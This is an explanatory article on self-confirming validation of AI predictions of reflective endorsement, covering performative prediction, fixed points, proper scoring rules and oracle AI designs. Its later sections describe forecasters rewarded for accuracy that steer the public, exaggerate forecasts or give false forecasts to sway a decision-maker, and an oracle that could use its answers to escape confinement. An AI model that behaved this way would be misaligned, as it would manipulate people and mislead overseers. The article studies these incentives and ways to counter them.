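# Self-confirming validation: testing AI predictions of reflective endorsement when AI supplies the information

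## What it means to test a prediction of reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give after informed, careful thought, as opposed to their first answer. Some proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) would use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to predict this approval, and then use the prediction to determine how an AI system should behave or which policies a public would back. Such predictions need checking, and the obvious way is to give people information, let them think, and ask what they approve of.

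A problem arises when the information comes from the predictor (the language model whose predictions are under test) or a similar model. People may then reach the predicted conclusions because that model's text influenced them. Self-confirming validation occurs when a prediction passes a test because the predictor or a similar model influenced the answers that researchers score the prediction against.

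### Why aim at considered views

People's present wishes rest partly on mistakes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that the median respondent in a rich country underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and that people base political preferences on such errors. People also say they want an honest assistant but, in the moment, reward the answer that agrees with them. A developer who trains on that approval gets a sycophantic model, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Kazeev and Phan would rather hold AI to a fixed floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, measured against outside benchmarks, than have developers predict reflective endorsement. But people who favour reflective endorsement can share their diagnosis.

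People may also regret next year an action that satisfies them today. And on many questions, they have no settled preference to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer and behavioural research for the view that preferences about new situations form during reflection. That is a good reason to let people reflect before asking them, and to care who or what guides the reflection. In that paper's method, a language model guides it.

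The best-known statement of the ideal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that the extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

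Fred's case is easy to test by opening both boxes and asking him again, because the diamond is in box B no matter who opens it. Most questions about values have no such fact to check. Yudkowsky graded their answers by distance from a person's present views. A short-distance answer is one the person would readily agree with once someone explained it. A medium-distance answer would look obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. A long-distance answer would be incomprehensible to the person's present self, so no survey could confirm it. The cases that are both interesting and testable are therefore mostly at medium distance, where somebody has to supply the education and argument.

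### Why a language model

The main argument for simulating deliberation is that it costs less than running it with people. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) presented his scheme as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition using the language models of the day. He estimated that one reasonably representative mini-public (a small, randomly chosen group of citizens who deliberate on a decision) would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI systems face millions of value-laden questions. He argued that a democratic process could write a constitution for an AI system but could not judge every training example labeled under it. He also estimated that GPT-3.5 was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest typist earning the American minimum wage, so a dollar would buy dozens of hours of simulated deliberation.

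In Leike's plan, people deliberate on a set of sample questions, and a model learns to imitate each participant from a page or two about their life and convictions. Copies of the model then deliberate on new questions and return an answer in minutes or hours. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that let a user object and start a simulated panel. He meant this as an approximation that uses few resources, and he wanted people to stay involved in important decisions.

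Other researchers have built parts of this. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models at Google DeepMind to stand in for individuals in a consensus-finding exercise. They define a good representative as one that gets the same outcome from the group procedure as the person would have. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on "digital twins" of citizens, adds that citizens can express finer preferences by conversing with a model in ordinary language than by choosing between candidates. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, call the language model "a tempting substitute" for real deliberation and ask what researchers must validate before anyone relies on it.

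### The usual test

Stripped down, the test has five steps.

1. Predict. The predictor states what share of a population will endorse a policy after reflection.
2. Inform. Researchers recruit a validation sample, meaning the people whose answers will score the predictor, and give them a briefing. A briefing can be any text to reflect on: a background paper, a summary, a list of arguments, a conversation with a chatbot.
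3. Reflect. Participants think it over, alone or in discussion.
4. Ask. They say whether they endorse the policy.
5. Score. Researchers compare the answers with the prediction.

A careful test also polls people before the briefing. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) does this to compare how much people and simulated people change their views after reading the same text. Without that first poll, a good score may mean little. A forecast of 64% takes little skill if 62% already agreed before reading the briefing.

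The asking step has a formal counterpart in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). Let $\tau$ be the actual course of events and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, $T$. $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$ measures dissatisfaction in hindsight. It is high when the person, judging from $\theta_T$, would prefer some readily available revision of $\tau$, and low when they stably endorse what happened. The result depends on the choice of $T$, as the paper acknowledges, but also on how the person came to have the preferences $\theta_T$. An AI system could lower $D_{\text{refl}}$ by reshaping those preferences, without doing anything the person had wanted beforehand, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ alone would not distinguish this from satisfying the person's original preferences.

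### How the predictor can reach the answer

The score measures foresight only if people's answers would have been the same whatever the predictor had said. One way to check this is to imagine that the predictor had forecast 40% instead of 64%, with the public and the policy unchanged. If people's answers would have changed too, the predictor affects the outcome, contrary to the assumption behind the usual test.

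A prediction can influence its own test most directly when participants see it. They learn that most people like them come to support the policy after thinking about it, and some adopt that view as a result. The published prediction is a fixed point if it equals the outcome it helps to produce. Researchers can easily prevent this influence by keeping the prediction secret until they have collected the last questionnaire.

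Sealing the forecast doesn't prevent the briefing from influencing readers. Suppose the predictor treats the effect on household bills as the deciding consideration for most people and forecasts accordingly. If it also writes the briefing, household bills will probably get the opening paragraph and the clearest example, and readers will weigh them heavily. The forecast and the briefing then agree because they have a common source. This can happen even if every sentence in the briefing is true and there is no intention to persuade.

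Leike's proposal includes a version of this path. He wanted an AI system to research each question and write an overview as neutral as possible, like a Wikipedia article, covering a range of arguments and the scientific uncertainties. The deliberators would read it, question an AI assistant and then talk to one another. Among the measures of success he considered, agreement between the simulated panel and a real mini-public was closest to what he cared about. But in his description, members of a mini-public also learn about the issue with AI help. If the same model, or two closely related models, wrote the overview and ran the simulation, agreement between panel and public would be weak evidence that the simulation represented people's views accurately. Leike saw at least part of this problem. He asked how someone who knows nothing about a subject could get help starting to learn without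 being pushed down a single track towards the final decision, and he left the question open.

The remaining path needs no contact between the study and the predictor. Participants arrive with views that similar models have already helped to form, or they look the subject up during the reflection period and read an AI-written answer. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 figures of more than one billion people a month using standalone AI systems and more than two billion a month seeing Google's AI search summaries. A briefing from a rival company's model may not help much either, because it could have much the same slant. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models from different developers, with most participants discussing policy proposals. The study found no significant overall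 difference between the models in how they moved people's views.

### A worked example

Suppose a predictor forecasts that 64% of a population will endorse a new policy on reflection. Researchers give half of a random sample a briefing that the predictor wrote, and the other half a control briefing that people wrote and checked without a language model. In the first group 63% endorse the policy, and in the second 52% do. The forecast is therefore off by 1 percentage point for people who read the predictor's briefing and by 12 for those who read the control briefing.

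The difference between the two groups, 11 points, is the influence effect. Write $p$ for the prediction, $E_M$ for endorsement after the model's briefing and $E_H$ for endorsement after the human one. Then

$$p - E_H = (p - E_M) + (E_M - E_H),$$

or $12 = 1 + 11$. A study with only the model's briefing measures the 1 and has no way to estimate the 11. Recruiting more people to read the same briefing would not help, because it would only fix the 63% more precisely.

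Sample size does matter for the comparison. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on an 11-point difference is about 14 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group the margin falls to about 4 points. (A full trial needs more groups than these two, among other things to catch the effect of showing people the prediction.)

The 11-point gap shows that endorsement of this policy depends on which briefing people read, but not that the 52% is right and the 63% is corrupted. The 52% is an independent comparison in the sense that the predictor did not write what those people read, but the people who wrote that briefing also had to choose facts and arguments. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody selects expert-curated materials for human-run deliberation from a "view from nowhere". The human authors may have missed a cost estimate that any sensible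 reader would want, in which case the model's readers were better informed. Or the model may have left out the best objection. Somebody has to compare the texts to find out why the figures differ. There may not even be a single reflective answer for either figure to approximate.

The human briefing also doesn't rule out every way AI could influence the answers. If both groups have spent the past year asking chatbots about the policy, that influence affects both the 52% and the 63%, and the difference between them excludes whatever part of it they share.

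### Deliberative polls

The most developed human-run source for such a comparison is the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. It responds to a complaint about ordinary polls, whose results the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes as surface impressions of sound bites and headlines. One citizen's opinion hardly ever changes a policy, so few citizens have reason to spend hours studying it, which social scientists call rational ignorance. The deliberative poll gives a sample of citizens a reason to study a policy and the time to do so.

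The organisers first poll a random, representative sample on the issues. They invite members of that sample to spend a weekend together and send them balanced briefing materials, which are also made public. Participants talk in small groups under trained moderators and work out questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in plenary sessions. At the end, the organisers poll the participants again. *The Academic debate*, by Fishkin and Luskin, describes a third questionnaire, used on arrival at the European poll Tomorrow's Europe, which can show how far people's views had already changed, perhaps just because they knew the weekend was coming.

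America in One Room, held in 2019, is the example that matters most for language models. It brought together 526 registered voters, whom the survey organisation NORC had recruited by randomly sampling addresses. Its briefing materials covered immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Wali and Tayyab use its data, as do Hewitt and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues justify using polls of this kind as a standard on the grounds that people who disagree about where opinion should move may still agree that the poll was a fair way to move it.

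The final survey in a deliberative poll measures the combined effect of reading the briefing, arguing with strangers and hearing experts contradict one another. Wali and Tayyab list this among the limitations of their study, since their simulated voters were mostly given only the briefing text.

A poll's date also affects what a match with its results shows. Participants in the 2019 poll answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the chatbots people use now could not have influenced them. But the results have been public for years and may be in the training data of models trained since then. A close match with the 2019 figures could therefore come from either prediction or memorization.

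## Public forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast is the simplest case of a prediction that affects its own test, because the public sees only a number. Social scientists have argued about such forecasts, mostly of markets and elections, since the 1920s.

### Prophecies that defeat or fulfil themselves

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. His reason, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), was that a forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. If farmers believe a forecast of a wheat shortage, for example, they may plant more wheat and prevent the shortage. Morgenstern concluded that this influence invalidates economic forecasts. He thought the problem affected predictions about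 society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case. His self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief about a situation and leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. The rumour changes what happens to the bank, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. Merton mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which prevents its own fulfilment, only in a footnote.

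Merton also warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right. Anyone who only compares the rumour with the outcome has to count the rumour as a correct prediction. To see the mistake, they need evidence of what would have happened without the rumour. Merton had evidence of this kind for another of his examples. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and short of work, many Black workers took strikebreaking jobs. But Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where Black workers had since gained admission to the unions. This suggests that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

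### When a correct public forecast exists

Morgenstern's argument has a gap, because a forecaster might allow for the forecast's effect on the outcome and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani made this reply for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon made it for elections the same year. Simon considered bandwagon effects, where voters move towards the side leading in the published forecast, and underdog effects, where they move towards the side trailing in it.

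Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can have an effect. They asked when a public prediction will come true despite its effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put the answer in terms of a response function. Let $p$ be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let $R(p)$ be the share of people who endorse the policy after the forecaster publishes $p$. The forecast is correct if

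$$R(p) = p,$$

which makes $p$ a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes support jump.

Support can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so $R(p) - p$ is at least zero when $p = 0$ and at most zero when $p = 1$. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere. On a graph, this means that an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

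Suppose $R(p) = 0.45 + 0.3p$, so each extra 10 points in the published forecast adds 3 points of support. The forecast matches the result when $p = 0.45 + 0.3p$, which gives $p = 0.45/0.7$, or about 64.3%. Suppose also that 52% would endorse the policy if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster who publishes this 52% will find that 60.6% endorse it. If they publish 60.6% next time, they get 63.2%, then 64.0%, and so on towards 64.3%.

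This forecaster therefore has two correct answers, 52% if the forecast stays private and 64% if it is published. Someone planning for the vote after publication needs the 64%. But however well the public forecast does, it won't show what people would endorse without hearing a number, which here is 52%.

A correct forecast can exist even when publication drives people away. With an underdog effect of $R(p) = 0.8 - 0.3p$, the fixed point is about 61.5%. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative "conceptually". The qualification is significant because the proof does not locate the fixed point, so the forecaster has to know $R$ or find the point by trial and error. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of a whole economy under uncertainty to show that a statistically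 correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Continuity can also fail. Supporters of a ballot measure might become complacent as soon as the forecast gives them more than half the vote. If they get 60% of the vote with any forecast up to 50%, and 40% with any higher forecast, then no single forecast is correct.

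The slope of 0.3 is only an illustration. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes bandwagon effects on policies as well as candidates. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong bandwagon and underdog effects are.

### Several correct forecasts

A straight line with a slope of 0.3 crosses the diagonal once. An S-shaped response can cross it three times. Such a response is plausible if people care about whether a view is becoming the majority view. Raising the forecast from 10% to 20% persuades few of them, because the policy looks hopeless either way, but raising it from 45% to 55% persuades many. One response function of this kind is

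$$R(p) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + e^{-12(p - 0.5)}}.$$

It has fixed points at about 22%, 50% and 78%, so for the same policy and public, the forecaster can publish any of these and be exactly right.

The 50% forecast is unstable because the curve has a slope of 1.8 there, so a forecast that is 1 point too high produces an outcome nearly 2 points too high. If a forecaster starts at 55% and keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast, the forecasts rise to 59%, 64%, 71% and 76%, and settle near 78%. If the first forecast is 45%, they settle near 22%. The set of starting points that lead to a given end point is called its region of attraction. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) derives conditions for finding part of such a region when a model learns from data that it influences.

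So the 78% forecast coming true is poor evidence that the public favoured the policy all along, because a forecast of 22% would also have come true. The forecaster's starting guess or incentives can determine whether the policy has a majority.

### The machine-learning version

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. Engineers often retrain a model because the data have drifted since they built it. Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that the model itself may have caused the drift. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

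Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix what it predicts. Let $z$ be one case, meaning a person's characteristics together with their outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the model's error on case $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

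$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Performative stability, the counterpart of the fixed point, means that a model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produced, so retraining on those data would not change it.

The two can differ even in the endorsement example. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and with suitable numbers its chance of heads follows the same formula as the endorsement rate, $0.45 + 0.3p$. Suppose the forecaster assigns everyone the same probability $p$ of endorsing the policy, and the loss is the squared difference between $p$ and each person's answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

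| Published forecast | Share who then endorse | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 60.6% | 8.6 points | 0.246 |
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | none | 0.230 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 7.5 points | 0.225 |

The forecast with the lowest loss, 75%, misses the actual share by 7.5 points. Publishing it pushes the public further from an even split, which makes individual answers easier to predict. This reduces the loss by more than overstating the share increases it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they stand. If researchers score only the overall share, as in the usual test of reflective endorsement, the 64.3% forecast gets a perfect score and the incentive to overshoot disappears. That forecast still adds more than 12 points to the 52% who would have endorsed the policy without it.

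Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the data that result, fitting a new model to them and deploying that. Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution $D(\theta)$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. (The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into the other.)
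- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. With high curvature, the best model sits at the bottom of a steep bowl, and a small change in the data can't move it far.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting point. Each round leaves at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the previous distance to that stable point. In the endorsement example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, so 30% of the distance remains after each round, as in the sequence from 52% to 64.3%. For the S-shaped response, $\varepsilon$ is 1.8, above the limit of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge when the condition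 doesn't hold.

The test used a real credit data set and simulated loan applicants who changed some of their characteristics to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was too large. The simulation assumed how applicants would respond, so it checks the mathematics but is not evidence of how strongly real people react.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reviews the half-decade of work since then. It reports that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, although a stable model is nearly optimal under some assumptions. A model can have several stable points. Stability is also much easier to check, because a developer needs only the data from the model already in use. To check optimality, they have to know how people would have responded to every alternative.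 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces give its developer no reason to doubt it.

### Calibration as evidence

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. People often treat a record of calibration as the best evidence that a forecaster knows what they are doing. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a forecast can match the outcome it influences, but they gave no efficient way to find one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplies a method:

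1. Run a forecasting algorithm that issues a forecast, observes the outcome and adjusts. Choose one whose total calibration error stays small even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast.
2. Save the forecasting rule from each of $n$ rounds.
3. For every new case, pick one of the saved rules at random and publish its forecast.

The method works because an algorithm that works against an adversary also works for a public that merely reacts to forecasts. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does for forecasts that don't influence outcomes. The forecasts can also be multicalibrated, meaning they match outcomes within many subgroups as well as overall. Perdomo assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their other characteristics. His result does not require $R$ to be continuous.

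Randomizing the forecast makes up for the missing continuity. In the case of the complacent supporters, the forecaster can publish 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The measure then gets 60% of the vote after the 50% forecast and 40% after the 50.1% forecast, which averages to 50%. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percent will find the forecaster almost perfectly calibrated, even though each forecast is about 10 points off.

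Perdomo proves that his calibrated forecasts are stable, but they can be far from optimal. In his example, the actual percentage is always 1 point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50% and 1 point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and slightly more is calibrated but has an average squared error of about 0.25, roughly the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% instead would make the public nearly unanimous and reduce the error to about 0.01. Perdomo concludes that good forecasters should sometimes steer outcomes. That advice would be perverse for a test of reflective endorsement, because the forecaster would get a better score by manufacturing agreement.

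More importantly for such a test, calibration can't distinguish foresight from influence. In Perdomo's setting, outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, so an observer might believe, he writes, that the predictor "is not influencing the data at all". A forecaster who knows an unaffected public well and one who has adjusted to their own effect on the public will both be calibrated. A good calibration record is therefore about equally likely in both cases and gives no reason to favour either explanation. It is evidence against a third explanation, that the forecaster has an influence and ignores it, like the one who published 52% and got 60.6%.

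Retraining can make this worse. Suppose a developer scores a predictor on people who have seen its forecast, updates it with their answers and repeats this with a new sample. If the response to a forecast $p$ is $0.45 + 0.3p$ and the first forecast is 52%, the error falls from 8.6 points to 2.6, then 0.8, then 0.2. The first forecast was exactly right about people who had heard no forecast, and each update made the predictor less accurate about them, even though the falling error looks like a model learning what people value. To detect this, the developer needs answers from people who saw a different forecast or none.

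### From forecasts to briefings

The definitions apply fairly easily to briefings. $D(\theta)$ stands for the data that follow when someone deploys a model, and it does not specify how the model affects people. So if one model both predicts endorsement and writes the briefing, $D(\theta)$ can describe the answers of people who read that briefing. The warning about stability also applies, since a perfect fit to these answers would not show how far the briefing had moved people.

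The response function carries over less well to briefings, which affect people through their content rather than through a published number. If researchers keep the forecast secret, the predictor has no fixed point to find. It only has to estimate what people tend to endorse after reading the briefing, which it can learn from earlier readers. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't transfer directly either, because it rests on the assumption that outcomes depend only on a person's characteristics and the published forecast, and two briefings with the same forecast can lead to different answers.

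Continuity is also harder to assume for text. Publishing 65% instead of 64% is a small change, but edits to a text have no comparable scale. Deleting the one sentence with the best objection from a briefing could change many readers' views, even if rewording every sentence would change none. The condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ is therefore hard to check for a model that writes briefings, since estimating $\varepsilon$ would mean testing many versions of the text on real readers.

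Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that in the basic theory, people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Researchers have developed versions with memory, and analyzing briefings would require one, because people who read one briefing still remember some of it when the next arrives.

A briefing can change people's minds by giving them a reason they had not considered, which is part of the point of reflection, whereas a bandwagon effect changes them because of what others think. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a split between an "appraisal" view, which treats the influence of predictions as potentially good, and a "mitigation" view, which would counteract it. Its medical examples show that accuracy is a poor guide to which view is right. When a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff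 may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, so the prediction fails and the patient benefits. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the death then counts as a correct prediction.

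## Forecasters rewarded for predictions that come true

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does better when events are easy to predict, so if its forecasts affect events, it can gain by making them more predictable. AI safety researchers have studied this problem in oracle AIs, systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world, because people act on its answers. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would use its answers to escape. Rewarding accuracy can encourage an oracle to influence events even without that assumption. A system that predicts reflective endorsement is also an oracle, and if it writes the briefing, it can influence people through several pages of text.

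### Why honesty normally pays

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. The rule is proper if reporting $p = q$ gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%.

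The squared error from the endorsement example, known as the Brier loss, is strictly proper. If $y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest at $q = 0.5$. A forecaster who believes the event has a 60% chance of happening expects a loss of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.33 from reporting 90%. If the report has no effect on the event, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, and can reduce it to zero by reporting honestly.

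### When the forecast changes the outcome

If people respond to the forecast, $q$ depends on $p$, and the forecaster can reduce the second part too. Suppose the public's response has fixed points at 50% and 95%. Both forecasts come true, so the error is zero and the expected loss is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A predictor that minimizes this loss will therefore publish 95% and make the public nearly unanimous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly warns that even a purely predictive AI may in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

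The Brier loss is the same whether people unanimously endorse something or unanimously reject it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Readers react to the forecast, and it matches the resulting chance of a run at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the loss gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run less likely.

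Even when there is only one fixed point, it may not be the best report. In the endorsement example, the performatively optimal forecast (the one with the lowest loss) was 75%, not the fixed point of 64.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. They also show that for a response function drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the optimal report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. Under the Brier loss, a small exaggeration near a fixed point adds almost nothing to the squared error but changes the outcome's unpredictability roughly in proportion to its size, so some exaggeration lowers the expected loss unless the fixed point is at 50%.

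The size of the exaggeration depends on how strongly people respond. Let $L$ be the most that the outcome can move for each point of movement in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier loss, the bounds that Oesterheld and colleagues prove become

$$|p - R(p)| \le L\,|p - \tfrac12| \quad\text{and}\quad |p - p^*| \le \frac{L}{1-L}\,|p - \tfrac12|,$$

where $p$ is the optimal report, $R(p)$ the resulting outcome and $p^*$ the fixed point. The second bound requires $L < 1$. In the endorsement example $L$ is 0.3, so the 75% forecast can miss the outcome by at most 7.5 points and the fixed point by at most 10.7. It misses by exactly those amounts.

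For yes-or-no questions, a different proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes. When there are several fixed points, even the special yes-or-no rules favour either the highest or the lowest.

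In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) tried another approach, which pays the forecaster a flat fee and penalizes any misreporting that an audit discovers. The flat fee removes the reward for exaggeration, but the audit has to compare the report with the true probability, which the forecaster was supposed to supply. Chan also found it unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm.

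A validation sample allows a simpler correction because researchers see many people's answers, not just one outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the estimated error. If a share $\bar y$ of $n$ people endorse the policy, the loss is

$$(\bar y - p)^2 - \frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n-1}.$$

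The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the sample. The expected loss is then zero at both 50% and 95%, so the predictor neither gains nor loses by making people unanimous. Neither figure need match what people would endorse without a forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) handles the choice between fixed points by having the oracle report a set of values and treating all the self-fulfilling ones equally. The public would then at least know that the announcement could decide the result.

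### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is a design for recovering the answer without a forecast. It works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read the answer.
2. Usually people read it. The oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever happens next.
3. Occasionally the system hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event. An automated process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

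The forecaster earns a reward only for hidden answers, so its best policy is always to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. In the endorsement example, that forecast is 52%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The self-confirming forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. This is the desirable result for a test of reflective endorsement, since the published forecasts miss only because they leave out their own effect.

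The design assumes that the oracle can't influence the automated scoring and that the erased cases produce a real answer. An oracle can't learn whether a medical treatment works unless someone tries the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Members of the public routinely break this condition when they ask several chatbots about a policy. A human trial based on this idea also has to withhold both the predictor's forecast and its briefing.

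Users can't read answers that are erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users can then read every answer, but an answer's accuracy depends on how well the system models a world in which users don't read it.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Another way to deal with the forecast's effect is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the share of people who would endorse a policy after briefing A and the share who would after briefing B. If the forecast affects people only through the choice of briefing, specifying the briefing in each forecast removes the effect. A new problem appears when someone uses the forecasts to choose the briefing.

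Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work in which action A succeeds half the time, action B succeeds a quarter of the time, and a decision-maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, the decision-maker picks A and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for A, the decision-maker picks B and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries A.

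Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes a zero-sum competition between two or more predictors. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i, q) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_j, q),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score and $n$ is the number of predictors. An easier outcome helps every predictor, so steering towards it gives none of them an advantage. Suppose a second predictor honestly reports 50% for A, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker now picks A. The predictor that reported 20% has an expected loss of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for its rival.

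Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker gets the best action and an honest forecast for it. No scoring rule outside the zero-sum family can achieve this without including a judgment about which outcomes are good. But the proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case where predictors have different information for future work. The actions must also be described in enough detail, because a forecast for "lunch at this restaurant" can still influence which dish the person orders.

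In Hudson's toy experiment, neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Ordinary training let the networks gain reward by influencing the choice. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about all eight overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented this and reduced the behaviour in networks that had already learned it.

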